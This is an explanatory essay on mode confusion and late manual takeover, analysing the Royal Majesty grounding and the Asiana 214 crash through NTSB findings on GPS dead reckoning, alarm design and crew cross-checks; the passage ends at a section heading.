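# Mode confusion and late takeover in the Royal Majesty grounding and the Asiana 214 crash

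## The two accidents and what mode confusion means

Mode confusion occurs when the person in charge of an automatic system believes it is in one setting when it is in another, or knows the setting but misunderstands what it does. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, links the problem to accidents and incidents in commercial aviation, military control systems and medical equipment. Mode confusion also occurred in the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty near Nantucket and the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents. In each, someone took manual control too late to prevent the impact.

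The Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At about 22:25 on June 10, 1995, it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Nobody was killed or injured, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. The officers believed the ship was on its planned track because the map on their radar display showed it there, but it was about 17 nautical miles to the west. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, its GPS receiver had lost the satellite signal because of a loose antenna cable and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, heading and speed, without outside correction. The autopilot steered by those estimates for more than 33 hours while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways. About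 five minutes before the grounding, the ship veered unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering.

Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco International Airport at about 11:28 on July 6, 2013, in clear weather. Of the 307 people aboard, three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. During the approach, the pilot flying pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, the system that moves those levers to hold a speed or a thrust setting, then changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, and they believed the autothrottle was keeping the aircraft at its approach speed of 137 knots. The aircraft slowed and sank below its proper path. By the time the instructor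 captain, who was monitoring the approach, called "speed" and added full thrust to abandon the landing, the aircraft could no longer climb away. The call came at 90 feet and 110 knots, according to the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*.

### Mode, mode confusion, handback and takeover

A *mode* is a setting of an automatic system that determines what the system controls and how it responds to a given input. For example, when a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, the car holds its speed if cruise control is active but slows down if it is on standby. Touching the brake pedal switches cruise control from active to standby, and the only sign of the change may be a small symbol on the dashboard.

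A driver who brushes the brake without thinking and still trusts the car to hold its speed is experiencing *mode confusion*. So is a driver who sees the standby symbol but assumes the system will cut back in if the car gets too slow. *Handback* is the point at which automation stops doing a task and leaves it to a person, with or without a clear signal. Here, it happens when the driver touches the brake. *Takeover* is the point at which the person starts doing the task by hand, which here means pressing the accelerator. Until then, perhaps for half a minute, nobody is controlling the speed, even if the car is on a hill with a truck closing in behind.

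The NTSB uses a related term, "mode error", for the wrong action or inaction that results from mode confusion. It listed the complexity of the 777's autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as one of the contributing factors in the San Francisco crash. The board found that this made mode error more likely.

### From Norman's mode errors to mode awareness

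The term goes back to early research on how people use computers. Donald Norman (1980) divided human error into mistakes and slips in *Errors in Human Performance*, a report on research at the University of California, San Diego. A mistake is an error in forming an intention, such as deciding on the wrong thing to do, while a slip is an error in carrying out a sound intention. Norman mentioned "mode errors" only in passing, as more likely with computers than elsewhere. Computer displays were then just starting to replace conventional instruments, and Norman remarked that pilots already did more managing than piloting and that computers had begun to control ships.

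In vi, a text editor of that period, a letter key inserts a letter in one mode and carries out a command in another, so a writer who loses track of the mode can damage a document while trying only to type. In 1983 Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* examined slips of this kind and looked for ways to prevent them through design. As *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarizes it, Norman's rule for mode errors was that the state of a system should be clearly available to its user.

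An editor like vi changes mode only when somebody presses a key, but airliners of the late 1980s could also change mode on their own. Reports of mode errors in cockpits first appeared around that time, according to Nadine Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a report for NASA, Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University argued that the older concept of mode error no longer covered the problem. A flight management system can change mode because a pilot presses a button, because the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to protect the aircraft from an unsafe condition. It can then fly for a long time without further input, so an operator who has lost track of the mode may do harm by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods called this failure to intervene an error of omission, and set it beside the errors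 of commission that Norman had described.

A pilot in such a cockpit needs what they called *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do. Anticipation matters because pilots check the mode display when they expect a change, not continuously, so they are likely to miss an unexpected one.

Their main example was the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore, which has a good deal in common with Asiana 214. A pilot could put that aircraft into a mode called OPEN DESCENT in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was leveling off at the previous target. The pilot apparently did this without realizing how close the aircraft was to that target. The engines went to idle, the automation held speed by lowering the nose, and the aircraft sank toward the ground short of the runway. The crew discovered the problem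 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Regulators had taken up the subject by the mid-1990s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a study after a crash at Nagoya, Japan, killed 264 people. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the resulting report, described concern about mode awareness on every aircraft type it covered, including the 777. It recommended that the FAA require airlines' manuals and training to explain when an autothrottle will or will not engage. The Asiana pilots misunderstood this 17 years later.

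The Royal Majesty grounding would hardly count as a mode error on Norman's original pattern, a user acting in the wrong mode, so the wider concept is needed to include it. A cable came loose and the receiver changed mode by itself, so the officers' part in the error was entirely omission. In the Asiana 214 crash, the pilot flying did something that changed the mode and then nobody stepped in, so that accident involved both commission and omission.

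### Three failures under one name

"Mode confusion" covers at least three different failures, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

A crew can fail to see that the mode has changed, as happened in both accidents. When the Royal Majesty's receiver lost its satellites, it showed SOL, for the lost position solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. All the watch officers told the NTSB that they had not seen these letters during their watches. At San Francisco, nobody noticed the word HOLD. The obvious remedy is a louder or larger signal.

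A crew can also see the change and not know what follows from it. Neither accident is a direct example, since no one reported seeing the indication in time, but both suggest that seeing it might not have been enough. The ship's officers testified that they understood SOL and DR and had seen them before. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that, with the possible exception of the navigator, none of them was fully proficient with the equipment, and cited their lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. Both can be true, because an officer may know what the letters stand for without realizing that the autopilot will go on treating the estimates as satellite positions. Sarter and Woods described a related problem, "inert" knowledge, which pilots can recite after a flight but do not use during it.

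The pilot flying Asiana 214 told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold, according to UPI's news report *NTSB* (2013). If he had read HOLD on his display, he might well have felt reassured.

That belief is an example of a broader failure, a wrong general picture of the system, which a person may hold for months before any mode change tests it. The 777 has a feature called wakeup that engages the autothrottle when speed falls too low, but it does not work in HOLD. The pilot flying thought it would always keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar belief about an alarm. It had usually sounded when GPS positions went bad, so they took its silence to mean that the positions were good, although it could not detect this particular fault. Both beliefs were understandable, because ordinary experience kept confirming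 them. Correcting such a picture takes training and clear documentation, or a simpler system, rather than a brighter warning light.

These failures also reinforce each other. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports an explanation from William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators on Asiana 214, that pilots' expectations govern where they look. A pilot who is sure that the autothrottle is controlling the speed checks the speed less often and has little reason to check the mode. Misunderstanding the automation thus makes a pilot more likely to miss a mode change, and missing the change leaves the misunderstanding uncorrected. For this reason, it would be hard to say how much of the delay at San Francisco came from a small text display and how much from what the pilots had learned. Sarter and Woods put comparable weight on both, tracing poor mode awareness to faulty mental models and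 opaque displays.

### Handback in the air and at sea

The word "handback" fits the Boeing 777 fairly well, because the system stopped doing a task that a person then had to do. Once the autothrottle was in HOLD, its motors no longer moved the thrust levers, and engine power depended on where the pilot left them. Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* describes the notice of this change, the word HOLD in green on a display in front of each pilot. The handback covered only thrust. The pilot flying had already deliberately disconnected the autopilot and was controlling the aircraft's pitch by hand, but he did not know that he also had to control thrust.

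There was no such moment at sea. The autopilot kept working properly until the second officer switched it off, but it steered the ship toward the wrong place because its position data had become unreliable. Checking the position against an independent source had been the officers' task all along, so it would be a stretch to say that the task of establishing where the ship was passed back to them when the satellite signal failed. Their neglect of that check had been harmless only while the automation had accurate position data.

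The difference affects any comparison of times. Roger Cox, who investigated the Asiana pilots' operations for the NTSB, counted 28 seconds from when the speed fell below 137 knots until someone advanced the thrust levers. That is a fair measure of how long the crew needed to act but did not. The 33 hours on the Royal Majesty measure how long a false position went unnoticed. For most of that time the ship was in open ocean, where nobody urgently needed to take the helm.

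### Did misunderstanding cause the delay?

Both crews misunderstood their automation and took over late. Some people close to the Asiana investigation treated the misunderstanding as the main explanation. AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, reported that Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and former airline pilot, thought the pilot flying had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do. Cox accepted that the pilots had misunderstood the autothrottle but did not think this fully explained the crash. The day was sunny, the runway was in full view, and several indications showed that the aircraft was getting low and slow. Cox found it hard to understand why none of the three pilots acted in time.

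The sequence of events gives some reason for that doubt. The NTSB found that the Asiana crew became aware of the low speed and low path at about 200 feet but did not begin to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet. A false belief that the autothrottle was holding speed can explain why they noticed so late. It explains much less of the delay after they noticed, and the board also named fatigue, poor coordination and weak supervision by the instructor among the contributing factors. On the Royal Majesty, by contrast, the second officer took the helm as soon as the ship veered, without knowing why it had, and the master learned that the GPS position was wrong only after the grounding. But before taking the helm, the second officer had passed over several signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB made that failure part of the probable cause, along with overreliance on automation,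 inadequate training and deficient design. It remains unsettled how much of the delay in each accident would have disappeared if the crew had understood the automation correctly.

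## How the Royal Majesty's GPS switched to dead reckoning unnoticed

On watch, the Royal Majesty's officers worked mostly from a console at the front of the bridge. It was part of the NACOS 25, an integrated bridge system from the German company STN Atlas Elektronik that combined an autopilot with a radar display. The display could lay a map of the planned route, including buoys and traffic lanes, over the radar picture. In NAV mode, the autopilot followed that route by calculating how far the ship was from the planned track and steering slightly into the wind or current to bring it back, so it needed reliable position data.

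The ship carried a Raytheon GPS receiver and a Raytheon Loran-C receiver, which finds position from radio stations on land. The NACOS 25 could use only one of them at a time and could not compare them. In the ship's three years of service, the crew had normally selected GPS. A gyrocompass measured the ship's heading, and a Doppler log measured its speed. Both instruments fed the autopilot and the GPS receiver.

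Raytheon designed the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver in the mid-to-late 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, when navigators still used dead reckoning routinely. With an optional interface box that supplied compass heading and speed, the receiver could cover a gap in reception by dead reckoning from its last satellite position. It could also fall back on another radio receiver, such as Loran-C, but according to the NTSB, Majesty Cruise Line had configured it to use dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that during the ship's construction it heard that Loran-C would back up the GPS, and heard nothing about dead reckoning.

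### The cable and the bell log

The GPS antenna originally stood on the radar mast, where the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the signals. The position then became unreliable for a few minutes and the radar map jumped, which the crew called "chopping". Majesty Cruise Line moved the antenna in February 1995, and the crew complained much less afterwards. But the antenna cable lay unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked. After the grounding, the company and the US Coast Guard found that the cable had come out of its connection at the antenna.

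The NTSB could not establish why the GPS antenna cable came loose. Someone had painted over the cable at least twice while painting the roof, and anyone on the roof could have kicked it or tripped on it. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) suggests that a crew member might have stumbled over it while lowering flags after departure. This is plausible, but no witness described it.

The time of the failure is much clearer because of the bell log, an automatic record of engine and propeller settings kept by a machine at the back of the bridge. The machine also printed the course and speed that the GPS receiver calculated. Without satellite signals, the printed course alternated between 197° and 000° and the speed stayed at 12.7 knots.

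| Time on June 9 | Course in the bell log | Speed in the bell log | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:52:02 | 197° | 12.7 knots | First loss of satellites; the ship was actually steering 333° |
| 13:09:06 | 336° | 21.3 knots | Satellite positions return |
| 13:11:46 | 197° | 12.7 knots | Lasting loss |

The odd courses and the fixed speed continued until after the ship reached Boston. Majesty Cruise Line explained these readings to the NTSB, and although the company had an interest in the outcome, the record supports its explanation. The same two courses had appeared for about a minute and a half at the pier, when the receiver had just come on and was probably still searching for satellites. The officers' speed record also averaged nearly 19 knots over the voyage, so a constant 12.7 knots cannot have been right.

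The lasting loss therefore began 33 hours and 13 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB's phrase "more than 34 hours" fits the time since the ship left the pier at about noon. The brief recovery is not surprising either, because a connection down to its last strands could well have failed, recovered for under three minutes and then failed permanently. In tests at Raytheon's headquarters that July, as few as one to three strands of the cable's shield wire kept the antenna working, while a complete break put the receiver into dead reckoning within two or three seconds.

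### The receiver's four warnings

When the receiver lost the satellite signals, it chirped for about a second, as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. The letters SOL and DR appeared on its screen and stayed there. The receiver also changed a status flag from valid to invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot, and closed an electrical switch that an installer could wire to a louder alarm or a flashing light.

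Nobody had connected anything to that switch on the Royal Majesty. The NTSB concluded that an external alarm, or an internal one that sounded until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. That seems right. The officers were used to chopping, which interrupted the signal for a few minutes, but the switch stayed closed for as long as the satellite signal was missing. They would have found it very hard to dismiss an alarm wired to it as chopping.

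The one-second chirp would have been easy to miss even on a quiet bridge. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to shipping associations two months after the accident, reports that the receiver was on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the console. Lützhöft and Dekker add that departure is a busy and noisy time on a bridge. This may help explain why nobody noticed the interruption at 12:52, but it is less convincing for the lasting one at 13:11, because by then the harbor pilot had been gone for about 40 minutes and the ship was on a steady course for Boston.

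The letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage, but they were small. Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, a book chapter by a former ship's officer, gives their height as about an eighth of an inch. Lützhöft and Dekker put them at about one-sixth the size of the latitude and longitude figures, which looked the same in either mode, so the position seemed normal to an officer copying it down at the chart table. The letters had also appeared during chopping, and the NTSB thought the officers might have learned to pay them little attention.

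Nothing changed at the console, where the officers spent most of their time. The NACOS 25 kept displaying the receiver's positions, and it could respond differently only on the basis of the status flag.

### An invalid flag that the autopilot did not read

Raytheon intended the flag for other equipment. The receiver sent its data in NMEA 0183, a format the National Marine Electronics Association publishes so that instruments from different makers can work together. The data travels in short lines called sentences, each of which identifies the type of device that sent it (GP for a GPS receiver) and the kind of information that follows. In Degani's simplified version, a sentence from the Royal Majesty's receiver before the cable failed consisted of "GPS", the time, the latitude, the longitude and the word "valid". After it failed, the sentence had the same form, but the position came from dead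 reckoning and the last word was "invalid".

The receiver kept the GP label because the standard offered no obvious alternative. One type of sentence, SYS, let a receiver report which system it was using, with codes for GPS, Loran, Omega, Transit and Decca, but none for dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore used GP in both modes and relied on the flag to show that the positions were no longer good.

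STN Atlas's designers, by contrast, expected a device with a GP label to send only satellite positions. If the satellites failed, they expected the position fields to be empty, the transmission to stop, a special sentence to report the fault, or the position to stop changing. They did not program the NACOS 25 to check the flag, so it treated the dead-reckoned positions as satellite positions.

It is hard to blame either company alone. In the version of the standard that Raytheon used, most sentences had no status field, so empty fields were the most common way to indicate missing data. The NACOS 25 also followed an earlier version than the receiver, and its design predated the sentence that Raytheon's version recommended as the minimum for GPS data. But STN Atlas knew about the flag and claimed compatibility with the standard that contained it. The NTSB concluded that the company should have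 programmed the NACOS 25 to read the flag. The NTSB also said that Raytheon's receiver should have identified itself as an "integrated instrument", a label for devices that combine several sources, rather than as a plain GPS.

The board also faulted the standard for providing no documented way to show that a receiver was in a dead-reckoning mode. This finding is a little too strong, because the NTSB's own report mentions that the version Raytheon used had a sentence type, GDP, for dead-reckoned positions. If the receiver had sent its estimates only in that form, the NACOS 25, which looked for a different sentence, would probably have found no position data and displayed a warning.

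Other faults in the same receiver would also have produced a warning. The table combines the results of the tests at Raytheon with STN Atlas's description of how the NACOS 25 handled bad data.

| Fault | Receiver's output | Result at the console |
|---|---|---|
| Cable breaks, heading and speed available | Changing positions from dead reckoning, flagged invalid | No warning |
| Cable breaks, heading and speed unavailable | The last position, repeated | Position-fix alarm |
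| Cable short-circuits | None | NACOS 25 switches to its own estimate and highlights the change |

The Royal Majesty had the fault in the first row, which differs from the next row only in that the receiver was getting heading and speed. The ship's receiver got them through the optional interface box. This feature, meant to keep positions coming during a satellite failure, also kept the failure from setting off an alarm. After the accident, Majesty Cruise Line switched to a different maker's receiver, a Northstar, which had no dead-reckoning mode and blanked its position data when it lost the satellites. The NTSB expected any such loss to set off an alarm on the NACOS 25 immediately.

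Degani calls the link between the receiver and the NACOS 25 a "machine-machine interface" and argues that designers should judge it as they would a display for people, so it should not hide critical information or misrepresent a machine's mode. This view is useful here because the mismatch between the two devices came before the officers' false belief about the GPS.

### Why the position-fix alarm stayed silent

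The autopilot had another check on the GPS that did not depend on the flag. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position from the gyrocompass and speed log and compared it with the position from the receiver. The officers could set the permitted difference from 10 to 990 meters, and on this voyage it was 200 meters. A larger difference set off the position-fix alarm, which was audible about 10 meters away and came with a warning on all the NACOS displays. If the difference was smaller, the autopilot used the receiver's position to correct its steering and restarted its own calculation from that position.

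This check failed because the GPS receiver, in dead-reckoning mode, used the same gyrocompass and speed log as the autopilot. Let *P* be the last position that the autopilot accepted, and *v* the ship's velocity according to those instruments. After a time *t*, the autopilot's estimate is *P* + *vt*. If wind and current also push the ship with a velocity *d*, a working GPS will give *P* + (*v* + *d*)*t*, and the two positions will differ by *dt*. In dead-reckoning mode, the receiver also gave *P* + *vt*, so the difference would stay essentially zero however far the ship drifted.

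The alarm had a further weakness, which would have mattered even with a good GPS signal. Because the autopilot kept restarting from the receiver's position, a difference could build up only between one accepted position and the next. At half a knot of drift, the difference would grow by about 15 meters a minute, so it would reach 200 meters only after about 13 minutes without a restart. The alarm was suited to catching sudden jumps in position and could easily miss slow drift.

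The alarm had usually gone off during chopping because poor signals made the calculated position jump. When the cable failed, the receiver carried on from its last good position, so there was no jump. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that no earlier loss of satellite signals on the ship had been so sudden and complete.

The alarm may have had one real chance to sound, when the satellite signals returned at 13:09. The receiver had been dead reckoning for 17 minutes, and its position should have jumped by the distance the ship had drifted in that time. At half a knot, the jump would have been about 260 meters, enough to set off the alarm, but at a third of a knot it would have been only about 175, which is too small. It is also unclear whether the autopilot was in NAV mode by then, because the NTSB's report says in one place that the navigator selected it shortly after departure and implies in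 another that this happened at 14:00. No officer reported an alarm.

### Half a knot of drift

After 33.2 hours of dead reckoning, the ship was about 17 nautical miles from its supposed position, an average drift of 0.51 knots, or about 950 meters an hour. At that average rate, an autopilot that compared the receiver's position with the ship's true position could have detected a 200-meter error after roughly 13 minutes, at about 13:25 on June 9, some 33 hours before the grounding.

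The drift was not constant. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a surface current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in a day, and that wind on the tall superstructure added to this. Near Nantucket the currents are strong and erratic, reaching 3 to 5 knots around the edges of the shoals. The average drift still agrees fairly well with the one outside observation. At about 20:42 on the last evening, two fishing boats reported a cruise ship in a position that the NTSB placed about 16 miles west of the traffic lanes, where a steady drift would have put the Royal Majesty. The exact rate early in the voyage doesn't matter much either. If the ship had first drifted at half the average rate, the difference would have taken about 25 minutes to reach 200 meters instead of 13.

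More seriously, no instrument gives the true position. The ship's only other position receiver was the Loran-C, which was less accurate near Bermuda because its lines of position crossed at shallow angles there. The navigator expected the Loran-C and GPS positions to agree within half a mile to a mile there, and within about 500 meters nearer the US coast. An automatic comparison with a 200-meter limit would have given constant false alarms at the start of the voyage. Even the widest setting on the NACOS 25, 990 meters, is only a little over half a nautical mile.

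A looser limit would have avoided this and still left plenty of time. Suppose the alarm had been set to sound at a difference of one mile, and the Loran-C had been wrong by a mile in the direction that hid the drift. The ship would have drifted two miles before the alarm sounded, which would have taken about four hours and left 29 hours before the grounding. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna and cable would have exposed the drift sooner, since a GPS position was normally accurate to about 100 meters.

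Even with an alarm, the officers would have known only that the position was unreliable, and they would still have had to find the ship by other means. More recently, a ship lost its GPS signal in the Red Sea, and its crew knowingly relied on the estimated position from their electronic chart system. The ship ran onto coral at 11.3 knots, according to The Navigator's *Loss of GPS leads to groundings, disruption and delay* (2025). *Spectrum of Liability* (2026) reports that it was more than 40 nautical miles from its estimated position.

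### What a failure analysis could have found

The NTSB described the loss of the GPS signal as a "silent", single-point failure because one broken connection cut off the ship's satellite position without setting off an alarm that the officers would notice. It concluded that the problem would probably have been exposed by a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the consequences for the rest of the system. The method was already standard in aerospace. It could have shown the need to compare independent position receivers, to make the NACOS 25 read the invalid flag, or to stop supplying heading and speed to the GPS receiver.

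The conclusion is convincing, except that an analysis of either product by itself might well have found nothing wrong. The receiver did what Raytheon had designed it to do, and the NACOS 25 could handle every kind of GPS failure that STN Atlas had planned for. The danger came from connecting the two, with the interface box installed and the external alarm left unconnected. Finding it would have required analyzing the equipment as installed on this ship and determining what the receiver would send if its antenna cable broke, which tests at Raytheon established a month after the grounding.

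The NTSB wanted one analysis during design and, if that one did not cover every variation in the connected equipment, another after the details were final. In its letter to STN Atlas, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), it asked the company to recommend a final analysis to all its customers, because installations often differed from ship to ship.

Lützhöft and Dekker object to the board's phrase "single-point catastrophic failure". They argue that accidents have several causes, each necessary and none sufficient, and that the phrase draws attention away from how misunderstanding between people and machines builds up over time. They are right about the accident as a whole, because a broken cable would not have put the ship aground if someone had checked its position properly during the next 33 hours. But the phrase is a reasonable description of the equipment. The autopilot took its starting point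 from the GPS receiver and its heading and speed from the same instruments the receiver used, so its check was not the second safeguard it appeared to be.

It was also unclear who should have looked for such problems. At an NTSB public forum in March 1996, manufacturers said they sometimes had trouble matching GPS receivers, speed logs and gyrocompasses to their bridge systems. They worried about what would happen as owners added and replaced parts over a ship's life, and thought an independent authority should make sure the whole system still worked together.

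## What the Royal Majesty's officers saw, and when they took over

Three officers took turns on the Royal Majesty's bridge, each standing the same two four-hour watches every day. The navigator had 12 to 4, the chief officer 4 to 8 and the second officer 8 to 12. One or two quartermasters kept lookout or steered for them. The master stood no watch but usually visited or telephoned the bridge two to four times during each one.

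The master required the officer on watch to plot the ship's position on the paper chart every hour. The officers copied the latitude and longitude from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the position on their radar map, so the pencil marks always agreed with the map. The NTSB concluded that this plotting, which looked like a manual check on the automation, verified nothing. The company had instructed officers in a circular to check the position at least every 30 minutes but had not specified how.

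For more than a day, nothing on the chart or at the console looked wrong. At about 12:30 on June 9, after the harbor pilot left, the navigator had compared the GPS with the Loran-C receiver and found their positions within about a mile of each other. The comparison was sound, but the antenna cable first failed some 20 minutes later.

### A buoy where the chief officer expected one

The ship's route led into the Boston traffic lanes, a pair of one-way lanes that keep ships clear of the shoals around Nantucket. Six buoys, BA to BF, mark the zone between the lanes. BA is at the southern entrance, and the master wanted to know when it came into view. He telephoned the chief officer about it at 16:45 on June 10, came up to ask again at 17:30, and telephoned once more at 19:30.

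At about 18:45, the chief officer noticed a radar echo seven miles away, off the port bow. It appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the BA buoy, and it coincided with the buoy's mark on the radar map. The object passed 1.5 miles to port at about 19:20, but he could not identify it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun. When the master called, the chief officer said that the ship had passed BA ten minutes earlier and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention the glare, and the master did not ask whether anyone had seen the buoy.

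The echo probably came from a different buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. By 19:20 the GPS receiver had been dead reckoning for about 30 hours. At the average drift of 0.51 knots, the ship would have been about 15.4 miles west-southwest of its supposed position. That is nearly the same distance and direction as AR is from BA, so from the ship, AR was almost exactly where BA should have been.

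Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the chief officer may have believed he had checked the position by two independent means, the map and the buoy. In a sense he had, because a radar echo does not depend on GPS, but by very bad luck the check gave the wrong answer. The NTSB faulted him for not identifying the buoy visually, and he explained that the GPS and radar displays had made this seem unnecessary. Even so, he could have passed on that nobody had seen the buoy.

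### The second officer's watch

The second officer took over at 20:00, with two lookouts. He had joined the ship on May 1 and had been standing watches alone for about three weeks. The chief officer briefed him on traffic, course, speed and position, but not on how he had identified BA. Soon afterwards, the second officer switched the one radar in use from a 12-mile to a 6-mile range, which Lützhöft and Dekker describe as normal practice when approaching restricted waters.

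At about 20:30, the port lookout reported a yellow light to port, and shortly afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights, also to port. The map showed the ship about halfway between buoys BA and BB, with no buoy close by, although a yellow light might not have seemed strange because all six traffic-lane buoys have one. The red lights were on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and normally out of sight from there. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no further action. When the master came up soon afterwards, nobody told him about the lights, and the displays showed the ship within 200 meters of its track.

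By then, the crews of two fishing boats had noticed the ship. At 20:42, someone on the *Sao Marcos* called a "cruise boat" in English on channel 16, the distress and calling channel. A few minutes later, someone on the *Rachel E* called twice and gave a position. In between, the two crews agreed in Portuguese that the ship was in the wrong place, until an unknown person broke in and asked them in English to change channels. A spokesperson for Majesty Cruise Line later said that this might have been the second officer, but the NTSB could not confirm it. Investigators learned of the calls only after the hearing at which he testified, so nobody had asked him whether he was listening.

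The board thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the calls conveyed no urgency and gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed the ship to be. The fishing boats' echoes should have been on his radar screen, although he had no reason to connect them with the calls. Lützhöft and Dekker say he could not have seen the boats on the 6-mile range, but this seems to be wrong. A man on the *Rachel E* said he had picked up the ship 8 miles away and watched it for half an hour. At 14 knots, it would have covered about 7 of those miles in that time, and it passed within about three-quarters of a mile of the boats.

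The next buoy, BB, should have come abeam at around 21:20. The second officer did not see it, either by eye or on radar. When the master telephoned at about 21:45 to ask about it, the second officer said he had seen it. The master came to the bridge at about 22:00, asked again and got the same answer. He looked at the chart and the radar map, was satisfied, and left at about 22:10.

A few minutes later, the port lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, probably waves breaking over a shoal. The second officer acknowledged this too, and the ship sailed through it. The lookouts also reported a flashing red light on the port bow during the watch. According to the NTSB, a look at the chart would have shown that the nearest such light was the buoy on Rose and Crown Shoal.

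### From the veer to the grounding

At about 22:20, the ship veered to port, then sharply to starboard, and heeled over. The NTSB did not explain why, but ships often steer erratically in shallow water, so the shoals may have been the cause. The second officer immediately switched from the autopilot to manual steering.

The officer had now taken over, but only the steering. Lützhöft and Dekker write that he was still certain the ship was in the traffic lane and thought something was wrong with the steering. Steering by hand could not help him much while he did not know where the deep water was.

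The master was working at his desk when he felt the ship heel. He ran to the bridge and had one of the lookouts take the helm. He turned on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He went into the chart room to verify the position and ordered hard right rudder, but the ship ran aground at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. It had traveled little more than a mile since it veered. The master had the GPS and Loran-C positions checked only after the grounding, and learned that the GPS was wrong by at least 15 miles.

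Once the master suspected trouble, he needed only a few minutes to discover that the ship was in the wrong place. There had been time to do this at almost any point in the previous two hours.

### How much warning each check could have given

The table compares some of the checks that could have exposed the error. The Loran-C and radar entries are estimates from the ship's average drift, its course and its speed.

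| Check | What it would have shown | Time before the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Compare GPS and Loran-C at midnight on June 9 | Positions about 5.5 miles apart | 22 hours |
| Identify the buoy at 19:20 by eye | AR instead of BA | 3 hours |
| Find the source of the high red lights | Radio towers on Nantucket | Nearly 2 hours |
| Set the depth alarm to 3 meters | Unexpectedly shallow water | Up to 40 minutes |
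| Set the radar to 12 miles | The island of Nantucket | About 15 minutes |

Loran-C offered by far the earliest warning. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS receivers when he plotted the 17:00 and 18:00 fixes on June 10, and that both times the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is very hard to believe, because *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* puts the ship about 14 miles off its route at 17:00 and 14.5 miles off at 18:00. The Loran-C position should have been about 14 miles west of the GPS position.

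The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C had malfunctioned during the voyage, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The board concluded that the officers had made no deliberate cross-check, but did not explain the chief officer's figures. He may have misread or misremembered the display, or reported the difference he was used to, since a mile is about the difference the navigator had found off Bermuda.

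Lützhöft and Dekker argue that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes mental effort, and that it was nearly impossible to tell what a difference meant from the numbers alone. Their argument is fair for the first few hours, when the receivers might have disagreed by a mile or two, but less convincing for the second afternoon. Fourteen miles to the west-southwest is about 17 minutes of longitude and 5 minutes of latitude, which an officer who plotted positions every hour should have recognized as a large difference. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* makes a similar point, estimating that the longitudes eventually differed by 25 minutes.

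The second officer said it was not his practice to check the GPS against the Loran-C, which he regarded as a backup in case the GPS failed. But on this voyage, comparing the two receivers was one of the few ways to find out that the GPS had failed.

The radar would have helped less than the NTSB suggested. The board said the second officer would have detected Nantucket if he had switched to the 12-mile range when BB did not appear or when the lookouts reported the red lights. But at 20:30 the ship was about 27 miles from where it would ground, and that spot was some 10 miles from the island, so the ship must have been at least 17 miles from Nantucket. On a steady course of 336° at 14 knots, it would not have come within 12 miles until about 22:10. A 24-mile range might have shown the island about an hour earlier, if such low land gave a clear echo at that distance.

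The depth alarm could have given the officers a better chance to notice the error. They normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 meters of water under the keel. In port they set it to 0 so that it would not sound continually, and nobody changed it back after the ship left Bermuda. At the usual setting, it would have sounded in water less than about 29 feet deep. The ship probably crossed such water on Davis Bank, about 8 miles southeast of where it grounded, where depths range from 15 to 40 feet. If so, the alarm would have sounded about 40 minutes before the grounding, at about 21:45, when the second officer told the master that he had seen the BB buoy.

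He could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button, but he had no reason to think the water was shallow. The alarm would have sounded and flashed a message on the display in front of him even if he suspected nothing. He might have dismissed that too, but this crew was used to responding to alarms.

### What the crew learned from chopping

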